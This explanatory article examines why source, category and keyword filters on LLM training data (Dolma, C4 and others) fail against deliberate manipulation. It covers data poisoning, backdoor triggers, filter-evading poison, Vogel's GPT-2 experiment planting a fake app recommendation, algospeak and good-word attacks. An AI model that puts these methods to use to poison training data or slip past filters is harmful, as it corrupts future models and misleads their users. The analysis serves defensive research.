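# Why filtering subreddits, tweet categories and keywords fails to clean training data against deliberate manipulation

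## What are exclusion rules, and how are they used to clean training data?

An exclusion rule is a fixed test that removes an item from a training set because of its source, its category or the words it contains. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, apply these rules to billions of web pages and forum posts before training begins. Most of what the rules remove is noise, meaning unwanted text whose authors were not trying to affect a model or pass its filters, such as site menus, pornography and garbled pages. The rules take little computing power and remove a great deal of noise, but they are much weaker against an author who wants a text to end up in the training set and can guess or look up what the rules test for.

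### How text gets into a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, software feeds the model text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, the model predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. This takes an enormous amount of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data along with its models. The models' pretraining mix holds 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages. The rest is mostly academic PDFs, computer code and mathematics.

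The web pages come from Common Crawl, an organisation that has run a crawler (a program that visits web addresses and stores copies of what it finds) since 2007 and publishes the results in dated snapshots. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) puts the collection at over 250 billion pages. The Olmo 3 team started from 104 snapshots with 252.6 billion documents. Filtering left about 39 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, roughly 4% of the original number.

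Fixed rules are common mainly because training datasets contain too much text for people to read. The filtering run for Olmo 3 cost about $11,300 in rented computers, which is trivial compared with the cost of training.

The stages after pretraining use far less text. Olmo 3 went through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens picked for quality, then a stage that taught it to handle long documents. Fine-tuning then turned the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations to imitate. Developers filter the data for these later stages too, but they choose or generate much of it themselves, so the crude exclusion rules matter most in pretraining.

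A chatbot can also take in text without any training. When it searches the web, software fetches a few pages and pastes their text into the prompt, the input from which the model composes its reply. This does not change the model's weights. A page found this way can change an answer within minutes of going online, but its influence ends when the chatbot no longer finds it. A page in a training set must first pass the filters, is mixed with trillions of other tokens, and takes effect only when the developer releases the next model. Deleting the page after that does not remove its influence from the model. Exclusion rules on training data do not affect web lookup, so evidence that someone has manipulated a chatbot's search results is not evidence that anyone has got past a training filter.

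### Three kinds of rule

A source filter removes all content from listed sources, such as web domains or subreddits (Reddit's forums, each with its own subject and volunteer moderators). It checks only the address, so a developer can apply it before extracting text from a page.

A category filter drops items that have a particular label or measured property. The label may come from the author, for example by ticking a box marked "adult", or from a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort text. The property may be as simple as length or popularity, as when a researcher drops every tweet that is both short and widely liked.

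A keyword blocklist is a list of words or text patterns used to remove matching items from training data. Matching is fast and requires no judgement about context.

Rules that filter by subreddit, tweet category or keyword test for something that usually accompanies bad text, such as a bad subreddit, a suspect category or a rude word. They don't check whether the text is true or why somebody wrote it.

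### Reddit in the Dolma corpus

Dolma is a corpus of three trillion English tokens that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024 for research on pretraining. Most of it comes from web pages, and about 80 billion tokens come from Reddit. Its documentation is unusually complete and includes individual thresholds. Soldaini and colleagues took the Reddit posts, which date from December 2005 to March 2023, from Pushshift, an archive of the site. They report 378 million posts, counting both submissions, which open a thread, and comments, which reply. Their summary of the finished corpus lists 377 million Reddit documents. Rules as strict as theirs almost certainly removed more than a million posts, so 378 million is probably the count after most of the filtering, not before it.

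The Dolma team first had to decide what counts as one document. They trained small test models on three versions of the Reddit data: every post on its own, the comments of a thread joined into a dialogue, and whole threads. The models trained on single posts scored best on benchmarks. Each Reddit post in Dolma is therefore a separate document, and the exclusion rules check it without the conversation around it.

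After dropping posts that were not in English, the team applied these rules:

1. Length. They removed comments under 500 characters (about eighty words), submissions under 400, and anything over 40,000. Submissions got the looser limit because they looked better on inspection.
2. Votes. They removed comments with fewer than 3 votes, counting upvotes minus downvotes. Low scores, they reasoned, are commoner deep inside long threads and on content that tends to start angry exchanges.
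3. Status. They removed posts that the author had deleted, that a moderator had taken down, or that the author had marked "over 18".
4. Place. They removed every post from 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that carried a lot of adult material.

Only the last of these is a source filter. The others are category filters, which rely on judgements that Reddit's users had already made for their own purposes. The team then ran classifiers for hateful and sexual sentences, dropped posts containing e-mail addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses, and removed duplicates. On web pages, a strict classifier setting that removed about a third of the text gave better models than a lenient one that removed 5.5 to 7.3%, but the team chose the lenient one because it needed the tokens.

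Soldaini and colleagues built the subreddit list by merging several existing lists of banned subreddits, then adding every subreddit in which more than 10% of posts were tagged NSFW ("not safe for work", the usual label for adult material). If 11% of a subreddit's posts have the tag, all its posts are removed, including the 89% without it. Subreddits that don't exceed the 10% threshold and aren't on the banned lists lose only the posts that another rule catches.

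Reddit's bans also cover inactive and unmoderated subreddits. Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, records that Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits on 29 June 2020, most of them inactive, and that it banned forums such as r/FlashGaming in May 2021 only because nobody was moderating them. An exclusion list built from ban trackers can easily include such forums.

The list is published on GitHub as a plain text file, alongside the tools that built Dolma, and the paper gives the thresholds for length and votes. This lets other researchers reproduce and criticise the corpus, but it also lets anyone check in a minute whether a given subreddit is on the list.

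### The C4 word list

The best-known keyword blocklist was used to build an older corpus, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020. They took the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and kept English pages. They dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark or had fewer than three words, and pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped any page that contained even one entry from the blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

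The word list used to filter C4 was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an audit of C4. A needless match that would remove one suggestion from autocomplete removes an entire document from C4.

Dodge and colleagues measured the list's effect by rebuilding the corpus with and without it. The last column and last row below are calculated from their counts.

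| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 1,270 |
| All rules except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| All rules | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Removed by the word list | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

The list removed under 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The pages it removed were on average more than three times as long as the pages it kept. This is roughly what one would expect from a rule that removes a page for a single match, because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word, whatever its topic. Dodge and colleagues found a good deal of harmless text in the removed pages and recommended against using such blocklists on web data.

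### What developers do now

Dolma and C4 are history by the standards of the field. Their successors have kept some of these rules and dropped others.

The Allen Institute has largely stopped using Reddit as a pretraining source for its own models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven sources for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Five of them come from a later version of Dolma, but Dolma's Reddit portion is not among them. Olmo 3 has no separate Reddit source in pretraining either, though pages from the site could still arrive through Common Crawl. For midtraining, the Olmo 3 team selected a set of academically relevant subreddits and had GPT-4o mini rewrite submissions and their comments as multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9% of the midtraining tokens. Unlike an exclusion list, this list names the subreddits to include, and all others are left out.

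Developers still routinely use lists of web domains to exclude pages. A common one is UT1, a catalogue of websites sorted by category, which the Université Toulouse Capitole maintains. *From Data to Device* (2026) uses UT1 to drop sites in categories such as adult content, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news from the training data for ELMOD, a small German model for phones. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) likewise begins its filtering of Common Crawl by dropping documents from domains associated with adult content, before any software analyses the text. Such rules can remove very few pages. For Olmo 3, rules on web addresses removed 0.9% of the pages, while rules on length removed 40%. This doesn't prove that the address rules failed, since a list of bad sites should remove only bad sites, but it does mean that other steps do almost all the cleaning.

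Developers also use source filters for purposes other than removing low-quality text. The makers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, block domains linked to propaganda and disinformation, which removes about 5% of the Russian documents, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). This rule and UT1's phishing and fake-news categories are among the few exclusion rules in current use that target people who mean to mislead. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus used a source filter to respect website owners' wishes. According to *Apertus* (2025), they dropped pages from any website that now blocks well-known AI crawlers, including copies from earlier years, before the site had objected.

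Word lists have had more mixed results. Gowtham and colleagues first tested a standard set of whole-page rules that included C4's list, which cut their sample from 42.4 to 23.4 billion tokens. They then dropped the list and deleted offending lines instead of whole pages. This version kept 27.2 billion tokens and produced a model with slightly better benchmark scores, 45.45 against 44.24. Several rules changed at once, so the gain can't be attributed to dropping the word list alone.

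Other projects apply word lists to web addresses instead of page text. The Olmo 3 team drops pages whose web address contains a banned word or part of one. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on models for Turkish law, describes the same approach for adult and gambling terms, with an exemption for known legitimate sites. Olmo 3 also uses a more lenient keyword rule for PDFs, removing them only if spam and search-marketing terms exceed 0.4% of all words. Word lists are still used to filter the text itself where other tools are scarce. *From Curated Data to Scalable Models* (2025) reports that researchers compiled a list of sensitive terms by hand for a Tibetan corpus.

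The developers described so far publish their methods, but many commercial developers don't. Soldaini and colleagues complained in 2024 that the companies behind GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 disclosed almost nothing about their training data, not even its size. Reflection, which released a large model called Beam in November 2026, is a commercial developer that does publish. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 245 billion raw web pages from Common Crawl and unnamed outside suppliers. It also reports that the English portion shrank from 47 trillion tokens after removal of duplicates to 14.9 trillion after fixed rules and 6.7 trillion after quality classifiers. The report describes how Reflection removed adult material in much less detail. Outsiders can learn roughly how heavily the company filters, but they can't check whether a particular subreddit or word was excluded, as they can with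 Dolma and C4.

### Measuring a filter, and attacking one

Two numbers describe how well a filter does its job. Recall is the share of unwanted items that it removes. Ettinger and colleagues tested the classifier that sorts Olmo 3's web pages by topic, and its recall for "Adult Content" was 0.575: out of every hundred adult pages in the test, it recognised 57 or 58. (The team uses the classifier to balance topics, so a missed page is not always a page that a filter let through, but a filter built on this label would miss the same pages.)

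A false positive is a harmless item that a filter removes. C4's word list contains "sex", so a biology page about sex chromosomes is a false positive. Making a rule stricter usually raises recall but also produces more false positives, so developers who need trillions of tokens have a reason to stay lenient.

Filters do very well by both measures on some kinds of noise. For example, software that converts scanned pages to text sometimes gets stuck and prints the same phrase over and over. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's detector caught 92% of the affected pages and wrongly flagged only 0.06% of the clean ones. But these repeated phrases aren't disguised, so the results are little evidence of how well a filter would catch text that someone has deliberately made to look normal.

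Data poisoning means putting text into training data to change how the trained model behaves. For example, a company might fill forums with invented praise for its food supplement, hoping that future chatbots will recommend it. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A coding model with a backdoor might normally write sound programs but leave a security hole when a request contains a certain odd phrase. Testers who do not know the phrase would see nothing wrong with the model.

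## Why is deliberate manipulation a different problem from accidental noise?

Recall measures the share of bad items a filter caught in a collection that was already labelled. For accidental noise, it predicts fairly well how the filter will do on new data, because site menus and garbled scans don't change in response to the filter. An author who wants a text to get through adapts to the filter, so the earlier recall no longer predicts how much the filter will catch.

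### Random misses and chosen misses

If accidental noise comes from a fixed distribution, the mix of bad items on the web does not depend on the filtering rule. If a rule removes a fraction r of these items (its recall), about n(1 − r) of every n remain in the training set. With one million bad items, a recall of 0.95 leaves 50,000 and a recall of 0.99 leaves 10,000, so improving the filter is worthwhile.

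Now take an adaptive adversary, an opponent who knows or guesses the defence and chooses inputs accordingly. Let H be all the texts that would serve this author's purpose, such as every way of praising a worthless food supplement. The author only has to pick from

S = {x in H : f(x) = 0},

which is the harmful text that the rule keeps. If S is empty, nothing gets through. If S has members and the author can find them, everything gets through, and one million items leave one million. Recall does not appear in this result. A rule with a recall of 0.99 does no better here than one with a recall of 0.5.

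A high recall doesn't show that S is empty, either. If the recall is 0.95, the rule keeps 5% of the labelled bad text, and all of that text is in S. Even a perfect score on ten thousand labelled items shows only that none of those items is in S. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, make a similar point about detectors that learn from labelled examples of past bad data. They consider such detectors better suited to natural noise than to adversaries, because nothing guarantees that future poisoned data will resemble past poisoned data.

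In practice most bad text is still noise, and only some authors adapt. If a share a of the bad items comes from authors who adapt, the number of survivors is n[(1 − a)(1 − r) + a]. With a million bad items, a recall of 0.95 and 1% from adapting authors, 49,500 pieces of noise survive along with 10,000 pieces of deliberate manipulation. The manipulation was 1% of the bad text before filtering and is 17% of it afterwards. At a recall of 0.99 it is half. Tuning the filter against noise leaves the number of manipulated items where it was, while the developer sees the total of bad text fall and may well conclude that the problem is nearly solved. (Whether 10,000 documents are enough to change a model is a separate question from whether they survive.)

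### What the argument assumes

This argument assumes the author knows the filtering rule, or enough of it. The lists and thresholds for Dolma and C4 are public, so the author can look them up, but has to guess when a commercial developer publishes nothing about its filters.

The author must also be able to retry easily. When the rule is public, they can run it on a draft before posting. With a hidden rule, they need some way to learn what happened to earlier attempts.

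The assumption that the harm survives rewording varies the most from case to case. If a developer objects only to a particular word, a text that avoids the word is no longer a problem, and S is empty because the rule tests for the harm itself. But an author can make a false claim about a product in almost any words and on almost any website. In many cases between these extremes, the author can get past the rule only by making the text less useful for its purpose. For these cases, the theory measures how much usefulness the author has to give up, instead of asking whether S is empty.

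### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own losses and gains. Its evidence comes from e-mail, not training data, but the structure is the same. The filter was naive Bayes, a standard method that scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores and flags the message if the total is too high. The simulated spammer had access to the scores. For each flagged message, it worked out which changes would bring the total under the threshold with the least loss to the spammer, and made them only if that loss was smaller than the gain from delivery. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not edit a message so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

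They tested this on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many of the 481 got through when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was mildest.

| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by a filter that expects the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
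| Add words, up to 200 characters in all | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter caught 80% of untouched spam but none once the spammer could add words, even though the filter had not changed.

The results in the last column are encouraging. A filter that checked whether a spammer could have produced a message by disguising another one recovered nearly all the performance lost to added words. It did worse against synonyms, where its recall was about 66%. It also had a large advantage that real filters lack, because it was given the spammer's costs and exact strategy, while the spammer assumed that the filter was still the naive one.

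Dalvi and colleagues also explain why existing methods for handling "concept drift" don't solve the problem. Concept drift is gradual change in the data that makes a classifier less accurate. These methods account for data that change over time, but not for changes caused by the classifier itself, as when spammers alter their messages in response to a filter.

The later theory of strategic classification generalises this to anyone who has a stake in a decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might use it, but parents who find out can fill an attic with unread books. In the formal game, one player, Jury, publishes a classifier f. The other, Contestant, starts at x and may then move to any y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth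 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant moves from a rejected x to an accepted y only if c(x, y) is below 2. Jury aims to classify the original x correctly.

A harmful text gets into the training data if the rule already keeps it, or if an adversary can easily turn it into a version that the rule keeps. A good rule against an adversary therefore makes every such version hard to reach. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a spammer can freely reword a message that links to malware, but removing the link would defeat the purpose. None of the three kinds of exclusion rule tests for features that are hard to give up in this way, and the features they do test for are often easy to change.

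Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a rule that comes close to the best possible under gaming when costs are "separable", meaning that a move costs the difference between a value attached to the end point and one attached to the starting point (going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books). On review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when only a little gaming took place. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method exists for all cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the global optimum as intractable.

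Making a rule gaming-proof also burdens honest people. The simplest way to defeat easy gaming is to raise the threshold by as much as people can easily raise their scores. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes a case where people who are fully qualified, and would pass an honest test, have to make an extra effort only because others might cheat. School applicants can at least make that effort, but people who write ordinary Reddit comments don't know there is a threshold and aren't trying to meet it. If manipulators could easily add ten votes to a comment, Dolma's threshold of three votes would have to rise to 13 to keep the same comments out, which would also remove every honest comment with 3 to 12 votes.

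### When a measure becomes a target

Hardt and colleagues connect gaming with Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated about monetary policy in 1975. The usual modern form is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. That covers several failures, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four of them. In its set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a measure M, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold on M.

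Three of the failures can occur without an opponent. In the regressional form, M equals G plus random error, so whatever scores high on M tends to have a positive error as well as a high G. In the extremal form, very high scores come from unusual situations where the relation between M and G no longer holds. In the causal form, the regulator's action breaks the link between M and G, as when a teacher trains pupils in test-taking and their marks no longer reflect what they know. A developer who filters by votes or by a quality classifier faces all three even on data that nobody has manipulated.

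The adversarial form requires an agent who knows what the regulator will select for. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the regulator uses the measure M = G + X, where X is everything that raises the score without serving the goal. For Reddit votes, X might include jokes, good timing and friends who vote for each other. The agent ties their own aim to X. If X averages zero, the agent's aim and the measure the agent has chosen are uncorrelated before any selection, so examining the whole dataset would reveal no connection. When the regulator keeps only items with a high M, those items have a high X and the connection appears, so the filter helps the manipulator.

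Gamed content is text that an author has shaped to score well on the signals that a filter, ranking or data pipeline uses. It can damage a measure more than random error can. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing further on the measure becomes useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it becomes harmful. The paper proves that which one applies depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. Such gaps are rare for many kinds of accidental error, but an author who works on the score and does not care about the goal produces them on purpose. Gamed content therefore plausibly pushes a filter towards the strong form, though the theorem is about distributions and not about authors.

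### Poison that passes the detectors

Robust statistics studies how well one can estimate something, such as an average, when part of the data is bad. The accuracy one can achieve depends heavily on whether the bad data is random or somebody chose it after seeing the rest.

Suppose a dataset has a million points, each a list of 10,000 independent measurements that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary point then lies about 100 units from the centre (the square root of 10,000). Now suppose bad points replace 3% of these and also lie 100 units out, so a test of distance from the centre passes them all. If the bad points lie in random directions, they nearly cancel, and the dataset's average moves by about 0.02 units. If an adversary places them all in the same direction, the average moves by 3 units, over a hundred times as far, even though the share of bad data and each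 point's distance from the centre are the same.

Text has many dimensions, since even a crude representation has one for each word in the vocabulary. Koh and colleagues note that the error of many traditional robust methods grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. They also doubt that better outlier detectors would solve the problem, because for many natural distributions an adversary can badly skew the averages even when the defender has a perfect model of normal data.

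Their main contribution is an experiment on training data. The standard defence at the time was data sanitization, which means removing the training examples that look anomalous and then training on the rest. Koh and colleagues tested five detectors:

- one that removes examples far from the average of their class;
- one that measures the same distance, but only along the line between the two class averages;
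- one that removes examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly;
- one that removes examples lying outside the main directions in which the data vary;
- one that removes examples far from their nearest neighbours.

Each detector threw out the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, and had to choose ones that would evade detection and do as much damage as possible. This is the same choice as picking from S. The attacks also relied on placing similar poisoned examples close together, because some detectors don't flag an odd example when several like it are nearby. Koh and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if it substantially raised the error against all five defences.

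The model's error rose from 3% to 24% when sorting Enron e-mails into spam and legitimate mail, and from 12% to 29% when sorting IMDB film reviews into positive and negative. None of the older attacks that the team tested could evade the defences. Comparing two versions of one attack on the Enron data best isolates the effect of adapting. The version designed without regard to the third detector reached an error of only 10% against it, while the version designed to pass it reached 24%. A defender who had tested only the first version would have greatly overestimated the filter.

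The attack barely changed the error on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. Earlier work by the same three researchers had shown that the first two detectors protect a model on those images when the share of poison is small. The two digits are so easy to tell apart that examples normal enough to pass the detectors can't do much harm. This is close to the case where S is empty, and it shows that a filter can beat an adaptive adversary when what it tests for is closely tied to the harm.

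The Enron figures may not apply to chatbots, for several reasons. The models were linear classifiers, which give each word a weight and add up the weights, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the attacks would work on neural networks. The attacker knew the clean data, the training method and the test questions. The poisoned "e-mails" were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any readable sentence, so a person might have spotted them at once. But the detectors adjusted to the data they were filtering, while Dolma's thresholds and C4's word list are fixed, which makes them easier to get past.

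Later researchers largely accepted that simple sanitization fails. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) states that such defences assume poison lies far from clean data, so stronger attacks easily break them. Much of the newer work it lists changes the training instead of the filter. Some methods vary the training examples at random, some have several models vote, and others limit how much any one example can influence the model. The paper also proposes its own method and reports that it eliminates various attacks while the model still learns from clean examples.

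### Filters for low quality

*I'm worried about adversarial training data* (Theia Vogel, 2023) applied the argument to language models. Anyone can post text where a crawler will find it. As far as Vogel knew, AI companies took few precautions against people who do this deliberately, and assumed filtering was meant to remove "low quality" data rather than adversarial data. Vogel expected a new kind of spam, written for language models rather than people, and compared it to search engine optimisation, the practice of designing web pages to rank high in search results.

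To show what such text could do, Vogel ran a small experiment with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Pretraining was too expensive, so Vogel fine-tuned the model on a public set of 51,760 questions and answers, mixed with 100 copies of one extra example, about 0.2% of the data. The example answered a question about hacking a neighbour's wifi by recommending a made-up app. The resulting model recommended the app for that question, for rewordings of it and for unrelated requests, including one about a flight to New York. With 10 copies, the effect was inconsistent. Vogel also asked the poisoned models to criticise an answer that recommended the app, as a developer might do to clean up a model's behaviour, but they tended to explain how to use the app instead.

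Vogel's experiment is weaker evidence than the argument it accompanies. It included no filter, so it shows what poisoned examples can do once they are in the training data, not how they get there. Vogel reports a handful of replies rather than success rates, and the model could not reliably add one and one. The hundred poisoned examples were also identical, so ordinary deduplication would have reduced them to one, when even ten had failed to work consistently.

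The claim about filtering has held up better, at least for developers who publish their methods. Dolma's and C4's rules target low-quality or unpleasant text, and the few lists aimed at people who mean to mislead, such as TildeOpen's, contain sources already identified as misleading.

### Secret and changing rules

A developer could try to stop people from choosing text that passes the filter by keeping the rules secret or changing them often. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

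In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how hard it is to work out how to get past a spam filter. Their attacker did not know the filter but could send messages to a test account and see which ones arrived. The goal was to find the message that got through with the fewest changes. The filters had learned from 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the type of filter and the attacker's word list. More than half the time, the resulting message needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible disguise. The attack failed at the first step in 16% to 28% of the runs, though Lowd and Meek thought that a real attacker could usually start again from another message.

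Simple rules are even easier for an attacker to learn. Lowd and Meek prove that an attacker can learn any rule of the form "contains A, or B, or C" with one query per feature. A keyword blocklist has that form, so an attacker with a 23,000-word dictionary could find every blocked word in the dictionary with 23,000 tests.

All of this depends on feedback, and a training filter gives very little. A spammer finds out within seconds whether a message arrived. Somebody who posts text for a crawler may wait months for the next model, and even then sees only its behaviour, unless the developer publishes the dataset. Lowd and Meek left open what an attacker can learn by observation alone. Secrecy should therefore work better for training data than for e-mail, if the developer keeps the rules secret and doesn't copy them from public lists. But even with perfect secrecy, a filter works only as well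 against an adversary as it does against accidental noise. An author who can't adapt still gets roughly n(1 − r) items through, and one who can guess part of the rule gets more through.

An attacker may need to guess only part of the defender's rule. Koh and colleagues built their attacks to pass all the detectors at once, partly to represent an attacker who does not know which one the defender will use. They then tested the attacks when details of the defender's training differed from what the attacker expected. The attacks still worked against most of the detectors. The exception was the detector that removes badly fitted examples, which greatly reduced the damage when the defender switched to a different training procedure, so keeping that detail secret did help.

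Hiding a rule can backfire. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error when people have to guess the rule minus its error when they know it. People who game a rule tend to move just past the boundary, so a small mistake about where the boundary lies can change the outcome for many of them at once. On a large set of loan requests, the price of opacity could be high. In their analysis, though, the harm comes from applicants who should have passed but fell short because they aimed at the wrong place. The developer of a training filter gains when a manipulator falls short, so the result applies more to lenders than to training filters. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where secrecy lowered the error.

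Spam filters have long been updated often, but spammers have kept adapting. When Dalvi and colleagues let a filter and a spammer take turns, the game in which the spammer could add words never settled. Words that made a message look innocent became common in spam and stopped working, so the spammer dropped them, and after a while they looked innocent again. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) notes that updates are expensive because each one needs newly labelled examples, and proposes a way to detect when a filter may be getting worse, so that it is retrained only when needed. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a learner who keeps updating the rule, and compares the learner's losses with those under the best single fixed rule, allowing for how people would have responded to that rule. Doing almost as well as the best fixed rule helps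 little if that rule still lets the manipulation through.

Random rules, which Vogel suggested, have a similar limit. If a rule keeps each item with some probability, the adversary looks for the harmful text most likely to be kept. If each such item has probability p of being kept and the adversary posts n of them, about np survive. To make p small, the developer must usually drop most of the honest text that looks the same.

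Training data do offer the defender one advantage that e-mail doesn't. In Hardt and colleagues' game, the defender sets the rule before anyone games it. But a web page may sit in an archive for years before a developer chooses the rules for a new model, so its author has to write it without knowing those rules. The developer can then apply them to everything in the archive, as the makers of Apertus did with website owners' later objections to crawlers. This helps only after somebody has noticed the manipulation and described it well enough to write a rule, and a model trained before then has already learned from it.

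## How do authors get past a list of forbidden words?

A keyword blocklist matches strings of characters regardless of their meaning. The software typically converts a page to lower case and then searches it for each entry on the list. The entry "sex" matches only that word in a whole-word search, but it also matches "Essex" if the software accepts parts of words. An entry can also be a pattern that covers several strings, such as both "color" and "colour", or the word "casino" followed by any number. Computers store each character as a number, so the Latin letter "a" (97) does not match the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it (1072).

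Spelling is a fair guide to meaning unless authors have a reason to disguise what they mean. To evade a keyword filter, they convey the blocked meaning without using the blocked words.

### From "vi@gra" to insinuation

Authors have long respelled forbidden words to get past filters. Spammers started writing "vi@gra" after filters began treating "Viagra" as a sign of spam (Lowd and Meek, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*). Chinese offers more ways to do this because many characters consist of parts that are characters themselves. The character for "add", for example, combines "strength" and "mouth" (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *SinoGlyphBench*, 2026). People can still read the two parts side by side as "add", but a string match for the original character fails.

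Other writers replace the word altogether. Algospeak is coded language that social media users adopt to get past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "panini" for "pandemic". Software can turn "vi@gra" back into "viagra" with a simple rule, but no rule leads from "panini" to "pandemic". The reader has to know the convention or guess it from the context. A developer can easily add "unalive" to a list, since the word has hardly any other use, but somebody has to notice it first. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) point out that hand-made lists of coded terms are hard to keep up to date. They tested software for finding new terms in three collections of social media posts, and the best existing systems achieved no meaningful results.

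Coded terms are even harder to list when they are ordinary words. On 22 September 2016, a thread on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, called for an "Operation Google". Google had just announced machine-learning software to detect abuse, and Twitter had similar plans. The plan was for users to poison these systems by replacing racial slurs with the names of companies and products, such as "Google" and "Skype", and to spread the new words on other sites.

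*Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of the board, found that "Google" appeared there that day at more than five times its normal rate, and "Skype" at almost double. The burst had died down by 26 September, though both words remained more common than before. The board's users wrote the original slurs as often as ever. The campaign's hashtags were rare on Twitter. The study counted five of them in a 1% sample of public tweets, and on the busiest day the most popular one appeared in 5 tweets out of 3 million. This count misses tweets that used the code words without a hashtag, which also existed. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, collected about a quarter of a million English tweets containing the code words and easily found over a thousand hostile ones. Neither study tested whether the campaign changed the behaviour of any company's classifier.

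Ordinary words with a second, coded meaning are also common in politics, where people call them dog whistles. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) gives the example of "soy", which some people use to call liberals weak.

An author can also insinuate. "Funny how the money always goes missing when he is treasurer" implies that a man is stealing, in words that nobody would put on a blocklist. Dodge and colleagues also note in their audit of C4 that hateful and lewd text can consist of innuendo, without any of the "bad" words.

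Finally, a list of English words does not catch text in Polish. C4 largely avoids this problem because it includes only pages that software identified as English with a probability of at least 0.99, although an English page with one Polish sentence may still pass. Developers of multilingual models need a list for every language.

### Dodging a moderator and aiming at a model

Most people who write algospeak want to reach other people without a platform hiding their posts or cutting their income. Many write about harmless or helpful things, such as support for people who self-harm. Their posts may also pass a training blocklist, but only as a side effect.

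An author who wants to change a model also needs it to connect the planted text with the prompts that people will type later, which are mostly in plain language. Somebody who wants chatbots to recommend a supplement during a pandemic gains little from posts about "the panini" unless the model has learned from other text that the word means "pandemic". Coded language therefore makes the text less useful to this author, just as heavy editing reduces a spammer's sales. The loss is smaller for an author who wants to spread contempt for a group, because the tone of the surrounding text remains, and smaller still for one who plants a backdoor, because an odd string of characters can serve as the trigger.

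Operation Google is a rare documented case of ordinary users openly setting out to mislead a learning system. They targeted moderation software rather than a language model, but the choice they tried to force on its developers also arises with training data. The developers could ignore the new code words and let hostile posts through, or teach the software that "Google" and "Skype" were slurs and have it flag harmless posts about search engines and video calls.

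### Padding a message with innocent words

Adding text does not help against a plain blocklist, because one match removes the page whatever else it contains. It can help against a filter that adds up evidence from all the words. Lowd and Meek ran the early experiments on this technique, which they called a "good word attack". The spammer leaves the sales pitch unchanged and adds words that are typical of legitimate mail.

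They attacked two kinds of spam filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, both trained on Hotmail messages that users had labelled. Both filters give each word a weight, but maximum entropy sets the weights directly to separate spam from legitimate mail. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| What the spammer could do | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
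|---|---|---|
| Guess good words from public text, with no feedback | 112 words | 149 words |
| Send test messages and use the first good words found | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Send test messages and search for the best words | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

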